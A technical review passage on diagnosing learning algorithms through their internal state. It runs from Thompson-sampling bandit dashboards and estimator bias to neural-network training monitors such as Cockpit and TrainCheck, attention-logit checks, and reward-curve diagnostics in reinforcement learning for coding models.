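Alpha and beta lag similarly when the program discounts them. Dividing S by S + F gives an average of past rewards in which older rewards count for less. Qi and colleagues use the same kind of average to estimate each arm's reward. If the program keeps choosing one arm with gamma at 0.95, the average age of the evidence is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 steps, the same as in a moving average over 39 steps. Plotting alpha and beta is therefore not an especially fast way to learn that a strategy has stopped working.

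A state plot shows a mistake in the update rule at the step where the program makes it, but a change in the strategy's true success rate takes time to appear. That delay comes from the algorithm itself, not from a window the developer picked for a moving average, so it helps explain why the program keeps choosing a strategy that no longer works.

### Low success rates in a program without faults

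Outcome curves can also make correct code look faulty. A developer who tests a bandit program in a simulator might find that the arms' measured success rates are, on average, lower than their true rates, even when the code is correct.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the arms' observed averages are biased downwards under a broad class of algorithms that favour arms with good results so far. An arm that starts with bad luck gets fewer pulls, so its average tends to stay too low, while a lucky arm gets more pulls, which bring its average back down towards the true rate.

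They work out a small case exactly. A greedy program tries two arms once each, then gives a third pull to the arm with the better result, with ties going to the first arm. Let the first arm be a "diversity" strategy with a true rate of 0.4 and the second a "similarity" strategy with a true rate of 0.2. There are three possibilities for diversity:

- It succeeds on its first pull (40% of runs) and gets the third pull. Its expected average is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7.
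- Both strategies fail (48%), and diversity gets the third pull because of the tie. Its expected average is (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2.
- Diversity fails and similarity succeeds (12%). Diversity gets no second chance, and its average stays at 0.

The overall expected average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.376, below the true 0.4. For similarity, the expected average is 0.152 instead of 0.2.

Nie and colleagues extend their result to Thompson sampling. They also simulated it 10,000 times with five arms and 100 steps per run. In 67% of runs, at least three of the five arms' average rewards were below their true values. The simulated rewards were normally distributed rather than limited to 0 or 1, so the size of the bias may differ for a program like AutoDiscover.

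Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula:

bias = −covariance(average reward, number of pulls) / expected number of pulls.

The bias in a strategy's average success rate is negative whenever better averages go with more pulls. Ordinary Thompson sampling with rewards of 0 or 1 has been shown to meet this condition. The size of the bias depends on the algorithm, so two versions of a program with different discounting rules could report different average success rates for the same strategy, even if its true rate never changed.

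Shin and colleagues also call the earlier result "misleading for practitioners", because it applies only when the arm and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Picking the arm that looks best, or stopping after a good result, pushes the bias upwards. For example, if a developer keeps testing an arm with a true success rate of 0.3 until its first success, the recorded rate will average about 0.52.

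Alpha and beta have the same biases, because without discounting, alpha − 1 and beta − 1 are the counts of successes and failures that make up the success rate. The flat prior can hide a downward bias when there are few pulls, since it moves low estimates up towards a half. The algorithm's update is still correct, because the posterior correctly summarises the evidence given the prior. But a developer who sees low posterior means over many simulated runs might look for a bug that fails to credit successes. Checking a few updates in the trace would rule that out.

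Developers can also use the counts to avoid the bias. If they add up the successes and pulls from many simulated runs before dividing, they will get close to the true success rate. This works because, as Shin and colleagues prove, an arm's expected number of successes equals its true success rate times its expected number of pulls. In the three-step example, diversity has 0.752 expected successes in 1.88 expected pulls, a ratio of exactly 0.4, which is its true rate. Averaging the success rates of the separate runs would give about 0.376.

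## How does a dashboard built on this principle work?

TS-Insight, the dashboard from Vares's thesis, is an open-source web application that plots data from the log file of a finished run. Vares designed it mainly for developers and researchers who build and tune programs that use Thompson sampling. They need to confirm that their code follows the algorithm, explain particular choices, and spot bad behaviour such as "arm starvation", where the program stops trying an arm.

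### The log

For each step, the log records the chosen arm and its reward, along with the alpha, beta and posterior draw of every arm, including those not chosen. Vares and colleagues publish this format in the tool's documentation, and the dashboard works with any program that writes logs in it.

Each entry records alpha and beta as they were before the update. A reward at step 235 therefore first changes the counts in the entry for step 236, and a developer who looks for the change in the entry for step 235 may wrongly conclude that the update never happened.

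The documentation includes a sample entry with two arms. One has a posterior of Beta(5.2, 10.1) and a draw of 0.85, and the other has Beta(20.5, 4.3) and a draw of 0.82, so the program chooses the first. The numbers only illustrate the format, but they show why the log needs alpha, beta and the draw. The first arm's posterior mean is 0.34, and the chance of drawing 0.85 or more from it is about 3 in a million. In a real log, that draw would be a good reason to inspect the sampling code, but it would look ordinary if alpha and beta weren't logged with it.

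The required fields omit some useful information. The discount factor appears only in an optional settings file, so a developer can plot the decay of old evidence but may lack the number needed to check its speed. The required fields also omit which paper the strategy picked. If a strategy keeps failing because of a bug in its own code, the dashboard shows the failures but does not help identify the bug.

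Vares groups the developer's work into four tasks, each with its own question:

- Diagnosis: what is the algorithm doing over time?
- Verification: is it working as intended?
- Explanation: why did it choose this arm at this step?
- Reliability: was the choice confident or risky?

### The four views

The main screen gives each arm a row of up to three plots with a shared time axis. The simplest is the barcode, which has a stroke at every step where the program chose the arm, coloured blue for a success and orange for a failure. Bursts of choices and long gaps are easy to see, which helps with diagnosis. Vares considered a stacked area chart of how often the program chose each arm, and a heatmap of arms against time, but preferred the barcode because it shows exact timing and order without much clutter. This seems right for debugging. If the program chose an arm in five of the last ten steps,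 a frequency chart can't show whether it alternated between that arm and another or chose it five times in a row and then dropped it.

The alpha/beta plot, which Vares preferred to a success rate or moving average, lets developers verify the algorithm's updates and decay. They can also use it to check whether evidence is discounted so aggressively that it disappears before it can build up.

Developers sometimes need the barcode to read the alpha/beta plot correctly. Suppose gamma is 0.95 and an arm fails every time the program chooses it. Its beta levels off at about 20, the ceiling on discounted evidence at this gamma, so the beta line is flat even though the arm keeps failing. A developer could mistake this for an arm that the program isn't using, but the barcode would show a solid run of orange strokes.

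A third plot shows the algorithm's belief about the arm's success rate. It marks the posterior mean and the posterior draw, and it shades a band of the most probable values, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The band is a "highest density region", the set of values with the highest probability density that together hold a given share of the probability, such as 95%. Vares chose it over alternatives including an equal-tailed interval, which cuts off the same probability at each end, and a full density plot for each step. Vares uses the band mainly to check reliability, since a draw outside it should be rare.

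The fourth view, the XAI ("explainable AI") Snapshot, is on a separate tab and compares all arms at one step. Bars show each arm's posterior mean and dots show its draw, so the developer can see which arm had the highest draw and whether it also had the highest mean. Vares considered a table and two kinds of dot or line chart, but chose bars with markers because they make the ranking quick to read.

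In the workflow Vares describes, a developer finds a suspicious pattern in the barcode, looks at the arm's belief plot, checks the updates to alpha and beta, and opens the snapshot for the relevant step.

### A run on the Appenzeller-Herzog data

Vares demonstrates the tool with a run of AutoDiscover on Appenzeller-Herzog_2019, one of 26 past literature reviews in the SYNERGY benchmark. The relevant papers are already known, so the recorded labels can stand in for a human expert. The strategies appear in the published figures as "Arm 7" and "Arm 8" instead of by name.

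At step 235, the program chooses Arm 8 and finds a relevant paper. The barcode has a blue stroke at that step, and the alpha line rises slightly. Vares takes this as confirmation that the program registered the reward correctly.

The tick does confirm that the right count moved in the right direction. The size is harder to check, because discounting makes it smaller than 1. Under the update equations in the thesis, a success changes alpha by

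gamma × alpha + 1 − alpha = 1 − (1 − gamma) × alpha.

With gamma at 0.95, the tick is 0.9 if alpha was 2, but only 0.5 if alpha was 10. Few people could tell from a plot whether a tick of 0.5 should have been 0.6. With the wrong gamma, alpha and beta would still decay along a similar curve, so Vares also goes too far in calling their visible decay "definitive proof" that the program is correctly reducing the weight of old evidence. The developer should divide successive values in the log and compare the ratio with gamma, after allowing for whichever discounting rule the code is meant to follow.

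At step 228, the program chooses Arm 7 although Arm 8 has the highest posterior mean. This is the draw close to 1.0 mentioned earlier, after which the program began to favour Arm 7. A developer who saw only the means might suspect a bug in the selection code, but the dots in the snapshot show that the program followed the rule and chose the arm with the highest draw.

The label that goes with this explanation is less reliable. Vares and colleagues define a step as exploitation if the chosen strategy has the highest posterior mean, and as exploration otherwise. If one strategy has a posterior of Beta(40,60) and another is untried, at Beta(1,1), the untried one has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.4. Choosing it therefore counts as exploitation, even though trying something for the first time is clearly exploration. This would happen often in literature screening, where relevant papers are rare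 and most tested strategies have means well below 0.5. A trivial difference between means, such as 0.301 and 0.300, can also change the label.

Vares's best run on this collection found 27% of the relevant papers after 200 steps and 92% after 500. If the case study uses that run, the switch to Arm 7 came near the start of the run's most productive period. The snapshot shows only why the program picked a strategy, so it can't show whether the switch caused the later finds.

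### Problems with the belief band

Vares calls the draw at step 228 a "long-shot" because it fell far outside the shaded band. But the band was set to hold 50% of the probability, so half of all draws should fall outside it. A draw near 1.0 may well have been improbable, but falling outside this band is very weak evidence of that.

The chosen arm's draw is even more likely to be outside, because the program picks it for being the highest. At the first step, all nine of AutoDiscover's strategies have flat posteriors and the 50% band runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The chance that the highest of nine draws lands inside it is

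0.75⁹ − 0.25⁹ ≈ 0.075,

so the chosen draw is outside the band about 92% of the time. Even a 95% band would exclude it about 20% of the time. Later in a run, the figure depends on how much the posteriors overlap. If one arm is so far ahead that it nearly always wins, its draws fall outside the 50% band only about half the time.

The tool also computes the band incorrectly. Vares and colleagues describe the method in an appendix. The program starts at the posterior mean and extends the band equally in both directions until it holds the required probability. But it limits the extension to the distance between the mean and the nearer end of the scale, so the band stops growing when one edge reaches 0 or 1, even if it doesn't yet hold the required probability.

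This causes trouble for arms that rarely succeed. After 19 failures in a row without discounting, an arm's posterior is Beta(1,20), with a mean of 1/21 ≈ 0.048. The widest band the method allows is from 0 to 2/21 ≈ 0.095, and the probability inside is

1 − (1 − 2/21)²⁰ ≈ 0.86.

If the user asks for a 95% band, the search stops at its limit and returns this band without a warning. About 14% of draws then fall outside it, instead of the intended 5%.

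The table compares the tool's method with the true highest density region for this posterior and for a U-shaped one.

| Posterior | Band requested | Band from the tool's method | True highest density region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,20) | 95% | 0 to 0.095 (holds 86%) | 0 to 0.139 |
| Beta(1,20) | 50% | 0.018 to 0.078 | 0 to 0.034 |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 50% | 0.146 to 0.854 | 0 to 0.146 and 0.854 to 1 |

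The first error is easy to fix by letting the search continue on one side after the other reaches the end of the scale. The search would then return 0 to 0.139. The second error comes from centring the band on the mean. The most probable values of Beta(1,20) are those closest to zero, but the tool's 50% band leaves out everything below 0.018, which is about 30% of draws.

In the last row, the tool wrongly shades the middle half, where a U-shaped posterior has its lowest density. An untried arm would reach that row's posterior after about 14 idle steps if gamma were 0.95, the program shrank the starting counts, and the floor on the counts didn't prevent it. If Arm 7's posterior was U-shaped at step 228, the plot marked a typical draw as rare. A developer can check whether this happened in the log of a run on this dataset, which comes with the tool.

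Vares preferred the highest density region to the equal-tailed interval because draws outside the region are the improbable ones. The simplified calculation loses that advantage, whereas the equal-tailed interval would at least have contained the right amount of probability in every row.

Vares also describes the band's width as a "risk tolerance" setting, which a supervisor could put at 90% for a risk-averse strategy or at 25% to encourage exploration. Changing the width can't affect the strategy, because Thompson sampling never uses the band and the run is over before anybody sees the plot. The setting would also be a confusing way to control warnings, because a 90% band flags about one draw in ten and a 25% band flags about three in four, so a cautious supervisor who wanted more warnings would have to choose the lower number.

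The band depends on a definition, an approximation and a setting, and the user has to understand all three to interpret a draw. Each can also introduce errors into the dashboard, some of which look like errors in the algorithm. Alpha and beta avoid these problems because the tool copies them straight from the log. Derived quantities are still worth plotting, since few people can picture Beta(5.2, 10.1) from its two numbers, but developers should test the code that produces them as carefully as the bandit.

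Each draw's percentile, the share of its posterior that lies below it, would be a better derived quantity for checking the draws. If the sampling code is correct, the percentiles of all arms' draws should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a long run. In the earlier example, where the code swaps alpha and beta, most of the arm's percentiles would be above 0.9. The developer would need to include the draws of arms that weren't chosen, since the chosen arms' draws are skewed upwards.

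### How likely was each choice?

To judge how surprising the choice at step 228 was, a developer needs the probability that the program would choose Arm 7. Thompson sampling never calculates this probability, which is only implicit in the posteriors.

Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, shows how to recover it. The probability of choosing arm 1 out of K arms is

P(arm 1) = ∫ f₁(r) × F₂(r) × … × F_K(r) dr,

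with r running from 0 to 1. Here f₁(r) is the density of arm 1's posterior at r, and each F(r) is the chance that another arm's draw is below r. The formula goes through every value that arm 1 could draw and weights it by the chance that all the other arms draw something lower.

For two arms with whole-number counts, the integral reduces to a short sum. The ten-step trace from earlier ended with similarity at Beta(3,6) and diversity at Beta(2,3). The sum for diversity has two terms:

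168/495 + 504/1980 ≈ 0.339 + 0.255 = 0.594.

So the program would choose diversity next about 59% of the time. The log format that TS-Insight requires is sufficient for this calculation because it records alpha and beta for every arm before each choice. A log of only choices and rewards wouldn't be enough unless the developer could replay every update from the start.

Jeunen also derives an exact formula for any number of arms, but it would be awkward for AutoDiscover because it assumes whole-number counts, and discounting produces fractions. The number of terms also multiplies with each added arm. With eight rival arms that each had a beta of 20, the formula would have 20⁸, or about 26 billion, terms. Approximating the integral numerically is much easier, and the developer can check the result by confirming that the nine probabilities add up to 1.

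Jeunen wants these probabilities for a different purpose, which is to estimate how well another way of choosing would have done, using data from a run that has already happened. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring ("propensity" means the probability of an action). It multiplies each reward by

probability under the new rule / probability under the old rule,

and averages the results over all steps. Rewards from choices that the old program rarely made count for more, to compensate for their scarcity.

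Suppose a developer wants to estimate the program's success rate in the ten-step trace if it had always chosen diversity. The steps where it chose similarity add nothing to the estimate, because a program that always chose diversity would not have taken them. Diversity's only success came at step 7. Just before that step, similarity was at Beta(3,4) and diversity at Beta(1,2), so diversity had a 60/168 ≈ 0.357 probability of being chosen. The success therefore counts as 1/0.357 = 2.8 successes, and dividing by the ten steps gives an estimated success rate of 0.28.

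This isn't very close to the true success rate of 0.4, because ten steps are too few. If the probability of choosing diversity stayed around a half, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. But over many runs it would average exactly 0.4, whereas the arm's plain success rate is biased downwards, as Nie and colleagues showed. The program's internal state lets us correct an outcome measure for the way the program collected its data.

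In a simulated recommendation task with ten actions, Jeunen used data from a different random policy to estimate the average reward that Thompson sampling would have earned. As the dataset grew from 100 to a million records, the estimates from three versions of inverse propensity scoring converged on the true value. This is good evidence that the method works, although the simulation used a regression model instead of Beta posteriors. Jeunen adds that the estimates often have high variance. For example, one success counts as a hundred if the policy that collected the data had only a 1% chance of making that choice.

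The 0.28 is an estimate of how well diversity would have done at each step of the literature screening, given the actual history up to that point. A full run with diversity alone could go better or worse, because the expert would have labelled different papers, the predictive model would have learned different things, and the pool of unread papers would have changed. Weighting the rewards doesn't account for these changes.

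### Bandits outside the tool's scope

Vares and colleagues designed TS-Insight for Thompson sampling and close variants, including versions that discount old results or keep only the most recent ones. They say its plots don't generalise to contextual, combinatorial or non-Bayesian bandits.

The main obstacle to using this dashboard for non-Bayesian bandits is its choice of plots. One common algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the arm with the highest score. It has no posterior and makes no random draws, so the belief band and the snapshot's dots would be meaningless. A different dashboard could still show UCB's internal state by plotting each arm's average and bonus, which would let a developer check that the program chose the arm with the highest total. A combinatorial bandit chooses several arms at once,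 so it would at least need a different snapshot.

Contextual bandits are harder to display. They take the circumstances of each choice into account, such as which country a customer is in, so an arm doesn't have one success rate that alpha and beta could describe. The program uses a model to predict the reward from the circumstances, and its state is what that model has learned. With a linear regression, this might be a few dozen numbers, but some contextual bandits use neural networks, which usually have many more.

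*Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits* (Maher, Gobbo and colleagues, 2024) takes a nearly opposite approach to Vares's. Its interface mostly shows outcomes. It is for operators without a background in statistics, who have to decide whether to keep a bandit running and which arms to remove. The central measure, "value gain", is the estimated reward of the current system minus the estimated reward of the same system with one part taken out. In the paper's example, a mobile game offers players purchases at different prices. The $0.99 offer has a value gain of 17 cents, meaning the game earns 17 cents more per player because the bandit can show that offer.

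Value gain uses the inverse propensity scoring that Jeunen describes, so even this outcome view depends on knowing the probability of each choice. It is also heavily derived, and it proved hard to interpret when Maher and colleagues interviewed three marketing professionals who would use the interface in their work. All three could tell from a headline percentage that the bandit was beating the original offer. They also understood that each offer's value gain was a comparison, but none could work out with what, even after extensive prompting. Three people are too few to establish how common this confusion is. All three also asked whether the results were statistically significant, and two wanted to know how many observations were behind each number, which an alpha/beta plot shows for a simple bandit.

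## Do internal signals reveal training faults that loss and reward curves hide?

A bandit's state fits easily on a screen, but a neural network's state can contain billions of numbers. Most of them are weights, the adjustable values the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. To train the network, a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss and its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. In the simplest method, the program then subtracts from each weight its slope times the learning rate, which the developer chooses.

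In *COCKPIT*, Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) made much the same argument as Vares, but for neural networks and several years earlier. They compare watching only the loss to debugging software without a debugger, because the curve shows whether training is going well but not why. Their open-source tool, Cockpit, plots statistics computed from the weights, gradients and losses rather than the raw state. An ordinary debugger can already display every weight, but they say this rarely helps anyone train a network. Cockpit's statistics show the algorithm's state less directly than alpha and beta do in a bandit, so developers depend more on the code that computes them.

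### Two runs with the same loss curve

The simplest argument for Cockpit is that two runs can have the same loss but need opposite corrections. For example, a network might have a single weight, θ, and a loss of θ²/2. The slope of this loss is θ, so a step with learning rate η changes the weight from θ to (1 − η)θ. The table shows two runs that both start at θ = 10.

| Step | Weight with learning rate 0.1 | Weight with learning rate 1.9 | Loss in both runs |
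|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 7.29 | −7.29 | 26.6 |

Two training runs can have identical loss curves but need opposite changes to the learning rate, so no analysis of the curves could show which change a run needs. For example, in a valley-shaped loss with its floor at zero, one run may creep down one side and need a higher learning rate, while the other jumps from one side to the other and needs a lower one.

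Cockpit distinguishes them with a normalised step size, which measures where a step lands relative to the valley. (Schneider and colleagues call it alpha, but it is unrelated to the alpha of a Beta distribution.) A value of −1 means the step didn't leave its starting point, 0 means it landed on the valley floor, and 1 means it landed on the opposite side at the height where it started. The first run in the table has a value of −0.9 and the second has 0.9.

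Nobody knows the shape of the valley in a real network, so Cockpit estimates it along the line of each step. It takes the loss and the slope at both ends of the step, estimates how noisy these four measurements are from the variation between examples in the batch, and fits a parabola. If the valley were a perfect parabola and the measurements had no noise, the slopes alone would be enough:

normalised step size = −(slope at the end) / (slope at the start).

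The slope in the direction of travel goes from −10 to −9 in the first run, which gives −0.9, and from −10 to +9 in the second, which gives 0.9. Real values vary a lot between steps, so Cockpit plots their distribution over the whole run and over the last tenth of it.

Schneider and colleagues compared each run's median normalised step size with its final test accuracy on four benchmark problems. All the good runs had a median above 0, which means they usually overshot the lowest point available, although a developer might reasonably assume that a reading of 0, where the step lands on that point, is best. The suggested reason is that overshooting gives fast early progress but doesn't let the weights settle, which fits the common practice of lowering the learning rate later in training. The best value differed between problems, and extreme overshooting gave poor results.

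The normalised step size shows whether the learning rate is too high or too low only if the developer knows which step sizes are good for the problem, and has to learn that from an outcome, in this case test accuracy. In a bandit, by contrast, the update rule determines the correct values of alpha and beta.

### Faults in the data and the architecture

Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which developers typically rescale to between 0 and 1 before training. If they forget, the model trains poorly but no error message appears. Looking at the images doesn't reveal the mistake, because common plotting software adjusts the brightness automatically, making both versions look the same.

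Schneider and colleagues reproduced the mistake on a standard dataset of small photographs, and Cockpit's histogram of gradient values showed it immediately. The histogram has a fixed default range of roughly −1 to 1, chosen to make such problems obvious. A histogram with an automatically scaled axis might have hidden the fault, as the image viewer did.

The scale of the inputs changes which learning rates work. In a linear model with squared error, for example, the curvature of the loss grows with the square of the inputs, so making the inputs 255 times larger lowers the highest stable learning rate by a factor of 255², or about 65,000. Large gradients have other causes, such as badly chosen starting weights, so the histogram narrows the search but the developer still has to check the data.

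A second experiment compared two networks that differed only in their activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. One network used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the other used the older sigmoid function, which squeezes every value to between 0 and 1. The ReLU network trained considerably better, but a histogram of all its gradients looked similar to the sigmoid network's.

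Separate histograms for each layer explained the difference. In several layers of the sigmoid network, many gradients were practically zero, so those layers could hardly learn, which is known as the "vanishing gradient" problem. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, and an early layer's gradient is multiplied by one such slope for each later sigmoid it passes through. Five sigmoids therefore scale it by at most 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001. The network-wide histogram did not show this because the layers near the output had far more weights than the rest.

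Internal signals can also prevent a false alarm. In another run, the loss, the size of the gradient and the distance from the starting weights barely changed for about the first 100 steps. During that time the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction was falling steadily, and training sped up soon afterwards. Without the curvature measurement, a developer might have concluded that the run was stuck and restarted it.

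These examples are convincing, but Schneider and colleagues chose them to show what their tool can do. They don't measure how many real faults it would catch, and they leave a user study to future work.

### Checking rules about the training state

The evidence is better for a tool that checks internals automatically. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 real "silent" training errors, which raise no error message but produce a worse model or a failure much later. About a third came from the developers' own code, another third from the software frameworks they used, and the rest from sources such as compilers and faulty hardware.

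In 2022, developers trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 processors over three and a half months. The training program split the large layers between processors but gave some processors full copies of certain small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug made the program limit the size of the gradients for these layers on only the first processor, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for 10 days. The developers found it by luck while investigating another error.

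The damage would have appeared when someone merged the copies into one finished model. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

A program can detect this fault by comparing the copies, without knowing the correct weights. TrainCheck, the tool Jiang and colleagues built, finds rules for checks like this by running training programs believed to be correct. It records their function calls and changes to the weights, then looks for relationships that always hold under some condition. One rule is that an optimizer step, the operation meant to update the weights, must actually change them. Another is that the program must clear the old gradients before computing new ones.

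TrainCheck's rules depend heavily on the conditions that limit where they apply. In the example run for BLOOM, the rule that weights should match across processors failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers were split across processors and were supposed to differ. TrainCheck kept the rule but restricted it to the layers that weren't split. It derived this restriction from a run on two processors, and the rule then caught the bug one step after the faulty code first took effect.

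In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 and came close to the cause of the other 8. The experiment also tested three kinds of detector that looked for spikes, stalled trends and other anomalies in loss, accuracy and gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). Together these caught only 2 of the errors, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether.

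This is strong evidence that checking internal state can find silent faults earlier and locate them. The comparison isn't a fair test of loss curves in general, because the errors were selected for being silent. But Jiang and colleagues did rule out uninformative alarms. They also ran a corrected version of each program and gave a detector no credit for alarms it raised on both versions. One anomaly detector raised such alarms throughout training because the loss was falling quickly.

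The gradient norm is an internal quantity, so the result also shows that a signal can be internal and still miss faults. TrainCheck did well because each rule specified what the program must or must not do. Summary signals are still common in practice. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on adapting very large language models, describes a dashboard that records loss, gradient norm and the number of invalid values every 500 steps, alongside test scores for the model's skills. Engineers inspect the plots and decide what to do.

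TrainCheck can also help explain a problem that the loss has already revealed. One user adapted a program to run on several processors and found that the model no longer learned. Jiang and colleagues applied rules from an unrelated program and found 100 violations. They dismissed 48 as irrelevant, but most of the others showed that the optimizer wasn't performing any updates. The user had given the optimizer the original weights, which the software later replaced with a new set.

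False alarms seem manageable when the rules come from similar programs. On programs without known bugs, the false positive rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck derived its rules from five or six examples. The two errors it missed involved quantities it doesn't track, one of them a miscalculated number of training steps. Because it stores only a short fingerprint of each array of weights, it can also detect whether two arrays are equal or whether one has changed, but not whether the values are becoming dangerously large.

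### Attention logits

Attention logits are one kind of value that can become dangerously large. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention layers determine how much each token draws on the others. For every pair of tokens, the layer multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other to produce a score, called an attention logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

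With two tokens, the higher-scoring one gets a share of

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their logits. A gap of 1 gives it 73% and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. At a gap of 10, a small change in either logit has almost no effect on the shares, so the layer receives very little signal to correct itself. Each layer has several sets of queries and keys, called heads, and this can happen in any of them.

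*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a known pattern in which the highest logit grows steadily, often almost linearly, and leads to overly concentrated attention and gradient spikes. This growth could be a useful warning.

The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from 2025, used the signal to intervene automatically. According to *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), their method measures the highest logit in each head and shrinks that head's query and key weights if the logit exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the highest logit is 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. That is encouraging, but one successful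 run can't show whether the loss would have spiked without the intervention.

A threshold from one model may be useless for another. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a highest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Between 26 and 28 of the model's heads were above Kimi K2's threshold of 100. During fine-tuning, the maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value and the logits didn't need clipping. An alarm set at 100 would have gone off constantly for no reason. The maximum's stability was the useful sign of health in this case.

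The maximum logit can sometimes help identify why a run failed. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) compares failures caused by a high learning rate with failures caused by corrupted training data. At step 1,000, around when the earliest failures occurred, some high-learning-rate runs diverged once their maximum logit exceeded 4,000, and some corrupted-data runs diverged once theirs exceeded about 1,800. If a run fails with a maximum of 2,500, bad data is the more likely cause, while at 5,000 it could be either. Some runs above each threshold stayed stable, so this correlation can narrow the possible causes but not confirm one.

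*One QK Channel, Many Sources* tested the cause of a training fault by applying different remedies at the same step after low-precision training set off an alarm. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting only the softmax calculation failed in both, with final losses of 6.45 and 8.07. This suggests that the fault lay in the queries and keys. Another softmax remedy worked, but only because it also reduced the gradients reaching the queries and keys. Two runs per remedy is a small sample, though the differences are large.

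### Choosing an internal signal that matches the fault

Logits can be awkward to read because most large models use FlashAttention, an efficient method that never stores the full table of logits. Huang and colleagues explain that a developer who wants the largest logit must either modify this highly optimised code or repeat part of the calculation.

They instead monitor changes in the query and key weights. Some low-precision versions of FlashAttention introduce small errors that consistently push the weights in the same few directions. After n steps, a consistent error of size b has added up to n × b, while random noise of size s has added up to only about s × √n. The two are equal when

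n = (s / b)².

If the consistent error is 2% as large as the noise in each step, it contributes as much as the noise to the accumulated change in the weights after 2,500 steps, and increasingly dominates after that. The error is much harder to see in the weights themselves, because their large starting values obscure the small changes.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues deliberately reduced the precision of some calculations while training a model with 8 billion weights. In one run, the pattern of weight changes became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while both the loss and the gradient norm were still falling. The pattern also pointed to the right part of the model, although the experimenters knew which fault they had planted and could choose a signal suited to it.

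In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. If the router treats all experts alike, or sends everything to one, much of the model's capacity is wasted. Some developers watch for this by measuring how similar the router's weights are for different experts, but research on routers gives reason for caution about raw weights.

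But adding the same vector to every expert's weights makes them more similar without changing a single routing decision, because all the scores rise by the same amount. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of about 0 in one openly available model and about 0.5 in another, even though both spread their tokens almost equally widely. They recommend routing entropy instead:

entropy = −Σ p × log p,

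where p is the share that the router gives each expert for one token. With 128 experts, the entropy is log 128 ≈ 4.85 if all shares are equal and 0 if one expert gets everything. It is a derived quantity, yet it answers the developer's question more directly than the weights do.

### Why reward curves are hard to diagnose

In reinforcement learning, the program's choices determine the data it learns from, so small random differences can grow during a run. Two correct runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) can end with quite different rewards. A developer who sees one disappointing curve can't easily tell whether a bug or chance caused it.

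The cause of a low reward may also occur long before the reward is given. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training language models to fix software. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. It gets a reward of 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. By the end of one run, an average attempt involved 83 exchanges between the model and its tools but received only one reward. An attempt can score 0 because the model made a bad edit, but also because the software environment failed to start or the tests were broken.

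Repeating such runs to average out the noise takes a lot of compute. LEGO-RL ran each of its main configurations only once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary. Measurements of a finished model are noisy too. On 500 test tasks with a success rate of 0.64, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500) ≈ 0.021, so a drop of two percentage points may be noise.

The average reward can also rise while the program is learning from fewer of its tasks. LEGO-RL makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences in reward between them. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there are no differences. For a task with success probability p, the chance of this is

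p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸,

which is under 1% if p is 0.5 but 43% if p is 0.9. In one run, the share of tasks with no differences rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the data to 51.4% in the last, because the model could now solve many tasks every time. The information comes from the rewards themselves, but the average discards it.

Vizarel, an interactive tool for debugging reinforcement learning, links plots to the experience behind them to help developers trace faults to distant causes. A developer can select part of a run and inspect the situations the program faced and the actions it took, which is quicker than searching a log for the moment the reward changed.

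### Separating infrastructure failures from learning problems

LEGO-RL has panels with a similar purpose for coding models. They link changes in reward to why attempts ended, how long each stage took and which tools the model used. In one run, the reward on validation tasks (tasks kept out of training) fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as if the model had got worse. The panels showed that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests. If the others counted as failures, even a perfect model couldn't have scored above 60/172 ≈ 0.35. The developers traced the problem to how the system set up the tasks.

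In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one exchange. The records showed that the parser, which turns the model's text into commands, didn't support the model's format. In both cases, the panels located the cause but didn't necessarily reveal the problem earlier, since the reward was already bad. Much of what they showed also described the surrounding system rather than the learner's own state, so these cases support looking at internals in a broad sense that includes that system.

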